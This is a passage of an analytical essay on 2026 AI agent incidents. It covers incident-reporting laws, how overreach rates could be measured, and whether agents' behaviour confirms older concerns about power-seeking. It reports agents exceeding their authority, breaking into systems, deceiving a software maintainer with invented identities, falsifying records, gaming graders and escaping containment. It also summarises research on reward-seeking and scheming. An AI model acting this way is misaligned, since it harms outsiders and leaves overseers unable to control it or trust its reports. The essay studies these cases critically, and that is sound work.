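|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
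| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| European Union, AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

*New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by The Paypers, gives the New York threshold and the main deadlines for both states.

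Which incidents are counted depends largely on the definitions. California's law counts four things as critical safety incidents: tampering with or stealing a model's weights, if this causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during tests designed to provoke it doesn't count. The EU's serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights.

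The three user cases would almost certainly have fallen outside all of these rules. The California duty would not have applied to Replit, because it built its agent on other companies' models, and nobody was hurt. The agent that attacked Shambaugh was run by a private individual, whom none of the rules covers, and the developer of the underlying model may not have known about the incident. Shambaugh might conceivably argue that the blog post infringed his rights under EU law, but the argument would be weak.

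The forged approval comes closest, since California's law explicitly covers deception that gets around controls. But the law covers deception of the developer, and Claude's false message misled a user about a website. New York uses the same term, so the result there would probably be the same.

It may be reasonable to limit reporting rules to disasters, because an emergency office that received 300 reports of deleted files a month would soon stop reading them. But such rules provide very little information about what comes before a disaster. In aviation, airlines and crews also report near misses, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues want something similar for AI.

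The deadlines are also less strict than they look. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, but the count starts when the developer discovers it, and some of the summer's cases went undiscovered for months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that responding to a real emergency could require information within hours or even minutes.

Matias and Zhang object to the rules' focus on the largest companies. The OpenAI break-in worried them less than a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers, who showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If somebody released such a worm, it would run on its victims' machines, and no developer would have a log of it. They therefore want independent reporting that doesn't depend on the largest companies. The observatory wants those companies to monitor and disclose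 serious incidents, and governments to have emergency powers to restrict AI services temporarily. These proposals are reasonably compatible, since companies can monitor how their services are used while outsiders collect reports from victims.

### What would turn counts into a trend

The missing denominator is the number of agent sessions or, better, the number of actions agents take. Companies have this figure and could publish it alongside incidents. If they consider it commercially sensitive, they could publish only the rate and have an auditor check it.

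The numerator has to come from a source other than complaints. A developer could draw sessions at random each month and have reviewers apply a fixed definition, such as the severity scale that OpenAI used for GPT-5.6 Sol. The samples would need to be large. Suppose reviewers find 20 serious cases in 100,000 sessions in May and 30 in June. This 50% rise is weak evidence of a real change, because the gap is ten cases and the difference between two such counts varies by about seven through chance alone (√(20 + 30) ≈ 7). In samples of a million, the same rates would give 200 and 300 cases, and a gap of 100 would be hard to attribute to chance variation of about 22.

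Developers would also have to separate the results by model and by what the agent had permission to do. Otherwise, the rate could rise because customers gave their agents access to more live systems, even though the models hadn't changed. Each time developers replaced the software that flags cases, they would need to run the new version on the old samples. They could plant a few known cases among the sessions to see how many the reviewers miss.

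None of this works for models that people download and run themselves, because no company sees those sessions. A research body could instead ask the same random sample of users every few months how many tasks they gave their agents, what the agents did that they hadn't wanted, and how they found out. The answers would be rough and would miss anything the users hadn't noticed, but researchers could use them to estimate the number of reported incidents per task.

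## Whether overreach to finish a task confirms the older concern

In most of the incidents of 2026, the agents seem to have been trying to finish a task. Omohundro and Bostrom had argued that capable machines would take resources and get round people whatever their goals were, so it is tempting to see the incidents as that prediction coming true. Spelled out, the inference needs four premises:

1. Nobody instructed or authorised the agents to do what they did.
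2. The actions came from a general tendency to pursue tasks past their limits, and odd test conditions don't explain them away.
3. Training and greater capability sustain that tendency.
4. People's oversight doesn't improve as fast as the agents do.

If all four are true, more capable agents will keep crossing limits, and people will increasingly catch them too late. This conclusion is weaker than Bostrom's because it doesn't involve a machine that guards its goal for years, but people would still lose control.

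### Whether anyone authorised it

Nobody told the agents to attack outsiders. One OpenAI model published its results on GitHub despite an explicit instruction to post them only to Slack. The British case is less clear-cut because the agents had a hacking task and open internet access, and AISI concedes that it never specifically told them not to manipulate people. It had not been clear to AISI that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

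But an agent doesn't have permission to do something just because its instructions don't rule it out. AISI could authorise an attack on its own simulated network but had no authority over a stranger who maintains open-source software, so no prompt could have made it legitimate to deceive that person.

Anthropic's cases support this premise least. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation, which comes close to authorising the attacks by mistake. The premise clearly holds only in the runs where the model recognised that its target was real and carried on.

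### Odd tests or a general tendency

In *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, Sam (2026) describes two interpretations of the incidents. Either the laboratories' security and testing were "slapdash and incompetent", or their models are about to escape their makers' control and become malevolent. Bad security explains how an agent was able to overreach, but not why it did.

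AISI's test is the nearest thing to an experiment on this. All seven models had internet access and no hacking filters. Five never overreached in 44 runs, while Mythos 5 did in nine of its 43 runs. If the setup alone explained the overreach, the models should have behaved more alike. The evidence is only moderately strong, because later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind, and some of the five models may not have been able to get far enough to do anything worrying.

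The unsolvable tasks are a more serious objection. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, and the agents at OpenAI mostly discussed tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. A simple model shows how much this can explain. Let q be the agent's chance of finishing within the rules, s its chance if it breaks them, and r the weight that its training has given to staying within them. The agent breaks the rules when

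s − q > r

Suppose r is 0.1. On an ordinary task where q is 0.9 and s is 0.95, the agent gains only 0.05 by breaking the rules, which is less than r, so it follows them. On an impossible task q is 0, and if s is 0.5 the same agent gains 0.5 and breaks them. The faulty tasks therefore explain why overreach was concentrated there, but not why r was so low that a test score outweighed breaking into a real company. In some of AISI's runs, agents also overreached when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

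People also give agents hard tasks outside laboratories, often because they are stuck themselves. The first signs at OpenAI came during training, and OODA Loop's *What Happened* stresses that models there shared ways to cheat "without the excuse" of a hacking test. GPT-5.6 Sol cleared out the wrong virtual machines during ordinary programming work, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, sent a false tip to the police.

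The tendency to overreach to finish a task appears in many models and settings, but nobody knows how strong it is in everyday use. AISI says there is no clear indication that anything like its own incident has happened outside testing.

### What the word "rogue" assumes

Some critics object to the way people describe the incidents. In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), Glyn Moody calls "rogue" one of those "unhelpful anthropomorphisms" that make good headlines and obscure important issues. The word suggests an agent rebelling for a cause of its own. Nobody has found such an agent, but none of the four premises requires one. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for a similar reason.

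Moody doesn't dismiss the incidents either. He reports that on the German wiki, OpenAI's agents created an account whose name looked the same as the administrator's but had one letter swapped for a Cyrillic one. Nobody knows why they did this, but the account could have misled people just as easily whether or not the agents had anything resembling an intention.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) made a deeper criticism a year before the incidents, in *Lessons from a Chimp*, which compared research on AI scheming with 1970s studies of whether apes could master human language. They argued that the ape researchers had attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdote and description, and never set out a strong theory. They urged researchers studying scheming to avoid the same mistakes. All twelve authors worked at AISI, which later reported the agent with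 the invented identities.

Parts of the 2026 record fit this criticism well. Anthropic made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote, and now regrets making them. Most of the alarming behaviour in AISI's report comes from a single agent, so the evidence is close to anecdotal.

The reply is strongest against the objection that the evidence is anecdotal. AISI reported overreach in 10 of 122 runs and Anthropic in six of 141,006, so readers can see how often overreach did not occur. AISI was also careful not to overstate what the agent understood.

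The critics had a point about theory, and some researchers have acted on it. In its *Apollo Update May 2026*, Apollo Research made tests for scheming its second priority, behind studying whether and how scheming will arise in future systems, explaining that tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

### Whether training rewards it

A model that does what its developers want behaves exactly like one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the two agree. (The grader is the automated process that scores a model's work during training.) Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes:

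1. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They also generated a set with the preferences reversed.
2. They trained one copy of a model on each set. The documents covered only what the authorities wanted and did not show any AI acting on it, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.
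3. They gave both copies the same tasks. If the copies' behaviour differed in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the model was seeking reward.

The second authority matters because a model that learns only what the grader likes may reasonably assume that users like it too. Training the belief into the model instead of putting it in the prompt makes the model less likely to recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

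They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. The odds of breaking the promise therefore differed about twofold between the two conditions early in training and 68-fold later.

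Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the versions generally sided with the grader more as training went on, while their behaviour in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little. So the training seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to whatever it had read. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. A version trained to reward-hack shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original.

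Anthropic's models show signs of something similar. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected traces of awareness of a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

These results are only about coding, and the o3 versions were not the product customers used. A model that seeks its grader's approval also differs from the machine Bostrom described, because it behaves well as long as the grader is good and appears to be present. But approval-seeking does fit OpenAI's agents, which were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked.

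### Why such a habit spreads

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduced a mathematical framework that measures which training pressures make a trait more common. One of its predictions is that for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 training attempts. A trick that works on only one kind of task has 10,000 chances to earn a reward if the attempts are spread evenly over ten kinds, but only 100 if they are spread evenly over 1,000. A habit of working out what the grader checks can earn a reward on all 100,000 attempts in either case. This is a problem for developers because varied training is otherwise a sensible way to stop a model from learning narrow tricks.

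A formula in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how quickly this can happen. In one common form of reinforcement learning, each batch of attempts changes a behaviour's weight by

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where π is the fraction of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is how far above average those attempts score, and κη is a constant of the training recipe. If two behaviours are equally well rewarded, one that appears in 1% of attempts gets a fiftieth of the push of one that appears in half of them. A rare habit can therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. The Beam team found that the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning did help to predict its later behaviour, but that some behaviours became much more or less common during it.

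If graders penalise overreach, Ā is negative and training makes overreach rarer. The formula is not biased towards bad behaviour, so whether overreach becomes more or less common depends on what graders reward and what they fail to notice.

### What newer models show

There is also evidence against the third premise. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo may have had too little of this training, or too little understanding of its own situation, for the effect to appear. The result still counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers.

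Results from the models released since the summer are stronger evidence that greater capability does not sustain overreach by itself. In OpenAI's test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target, Sol did so in 48% of cases and the more capable GPT-6 Astra in none. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In its earlier cheating study, AISI found no clear trend with capability.

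But 30% is a high rate for a severely harmful action, and an internal OpenAI model escaped from a restricted environment in September, after two months of work on containment. The zero for Astra may also make it look safer than it is. Højmark and colleagues show GPT-5.5 recognising a conflict between a grader and a user as a test, and siding with the user for that reason. If a model can do that, a good score on a test with an obvious right answer may show only that the model can identify the answer the testers want.

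So the premise is too strong. Training can create and strengthen the tendency, but developers who know about it can also reduce it, at least on tests like the ones they trained for.

### Whether oversight keeps pace

Hugging Face's reconstruction of the break-in lists roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Someone who spent a minute on each would need more than seven working weeks to read them. But Hugging Face relied substantially on its own AI-based defences to detect the break-in, so showing that agents work faster than people doesn't prove the fourth premise. The premise must be that monitors, alerts and the people who respond to them are together falling behind.

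Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, argues that AI systems are becoming more capable faster than developers are learning to align them. One piece of evidence is a test of how much Claude could speed up a small model's training code, which rose from threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. Claude also leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. These figures show that there is much more to oversee, but they don't measure oversight. Hobbhahn's company also offers a monitoring product. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, similarly argues that the laboratories moved quickly to contain AI agents after the summer, but that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace.

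AISI provides better evidence because it is admitting its own mistake. It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The Institute for Security and Technology had found a similar lag in 2025, when it ran two exercises simulating a loss of control at an AI laboratory.

However, OpenAI took 68 days to act in the summer but less than a week in September, so oversight can evidently improve a great deal after a scare. The fourth premise was true of the first half of 2026, and it is too early to say whether it still is. It would be more reassuring if a company had tightened its monitoring before an incident forced it to.

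### A lasting goal or only a hard task

The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that the agents were trying to complete the task, or to appear to, and had no broader goal. This conclusion is probably the best objection to the claim that the incidents confirm Bostrom's argument, which was about a machine that protects its goal from anyone who might change it.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) makes the distinction more precise by examining whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and control mechanisms. By that standard, AISI's agent was not scheming. It deceived strangers, but no agent in that test tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's systems. OpenAI's agents came closer to scheming because they broke into OpenAI's systems and tried to falsify records of what they had done, though apparently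 they did so to influence a score.

Instrumental convergence can occur even when a goal lasts only an afternoon, because extra access and resources are just as useful for a short-lived goal. To publish its software package, Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. It tried to get money to pay for a number, failed, and found a free email provider. Nobody had given it the goal of getting money, and it had no use for money beyond that step.

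A lasting goal changes which steps are worth taking. Suppose an agent counts the risk of stealing a password as 5 points, and the password is worth 2 points on each task. An agent that cares only about its current task would leave the password alone, but one that cares about its next ten tasks would take it, because the 20 points it gains outweigh the risk. An agent with a short-term goal also has hardly any reason to resist retraining next month, or to behave well for a year while it waits for an opportunity. Those are the behaviours that would make a loss of control permanent, and the incidents provide almost no evidence of them.

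However, a short task can turn into a long one, because an agent that tries to be certain it has finished may never have a reason to stop. Bostrom's agent, for example, keeps checking its 32 paperclips. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face already had the right answer but went on for days because they weren't sure the scoring program would accept it.

### Level 2, 3 or 4

The institute placed the summer's incidents at Level 2 on its scale because the behaviour had reached real systems and the cases converged on one indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition. The August analysis treats both conditions as necessary for Level 2, but the scale that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published in February joins them with "or", so either would have been enough.

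The British case, which the institute considers the most concerning, seems to belong above that level. The institute counts three indicators in it: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. Three indicators in a single case is one of the criteria for Level 4. Strategic concealment is another, and the agent seems to have met it by disguising its earlier activity after someone questioned its code.

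The case therefore meets only part of Level 4. AISI found no resulting harm, and the incidents were not widespread. Level 4 also mentions systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms. That phrase more naturally refers to the safeguards on the AI system itself, which this agent left alone. A maintainer's review could arguably count as a safety mechanism too, and AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance kept the agent from succeeding. But AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its alert, so calling this case severe would leave little room on the scale for one that people struggled to stop.

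Level 3 fits better. The case clearly meets one of its criteria, which is two or more indicators in the same system. Another criterion is several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern. The institute describes the incidents in nearly the same way, saying that they "manifested in deployment, not just in testing" and converged on one indicator. It could defend Level 2 by treating the incidents as findings from tests, but then it would have to give up its claim about deployment.

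A higher grade still wouldn't settle whether the older concern was right, because the scale is based on behaviour. An agent that lies to finish a task can receive the same grade as one that lies to protect a lasting goal.

### What each side should have predicted

The incidents can be read in three main ways. The first is that agents are developing lasting goals. The second is that they have only short-term goals but will break rules to achieve hard ones. The third is that people ran bad tests and the agents did nothing unusual. The table shows what each reading predicts.

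| Question | Lasting goals | Hard tasks | Bad tests | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When do agents overreach? | Whenever it helps later on, even during easy tasks | Mostly when they are stuck | Where limits or instructions are faulty | Mostly on hard or impossible tasks, with some cases in ordinary work |
| Whom do they deceive? | Above all, the people who could retrain them | Whoever is in the way | Nobody, except by mistake | Mainly a maintainer and a scoring program |
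| What do they do with access afterwards? | Keep it and extend it | Lose interest once sure of success | Nothing | Some kept going after finding the answer, to make sure it would pass |
| Do they obey a clear stop order? | Less often as they grow more capable | Usually, with lapses near the end of a task | Yes | Leading models nearly always do in tests; OpenAI's kill switch failed in September, for unclear reasons |
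| What happens after developers respond? | Overreach seems to stop, then returns in a hidden form | It falls, then returns on harder tasks | It stops | It has fallen in newer models but not stopped |

The second reading fits best. The third explains the agent that invented identities least well, since no fault in a test would make a harmless program do that. The first remains possible mainly because it predicts that the worst behaviour would be hidden, which also makes it the hardest to test.

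Both sides deserve some credit for what they predicted before 2026. The early signs of power-seeking that Carlsmith listed in 2021 were a bold prediction at the time, and all of them have since appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor expected familiar precautions to keep working, and in the British case ordinary caution by a maintainer and a member of the public was enough.

Developers say they are fixing the faulty tests, so the next year should help distinguish the second reading from the third. If agents stop overreaching once their tasks are solvable and their sandboxes work, bad tests were most of the problem. If they overreach again whenever developers give them harder tasks, the bad tests only exposed a problem that was already there.
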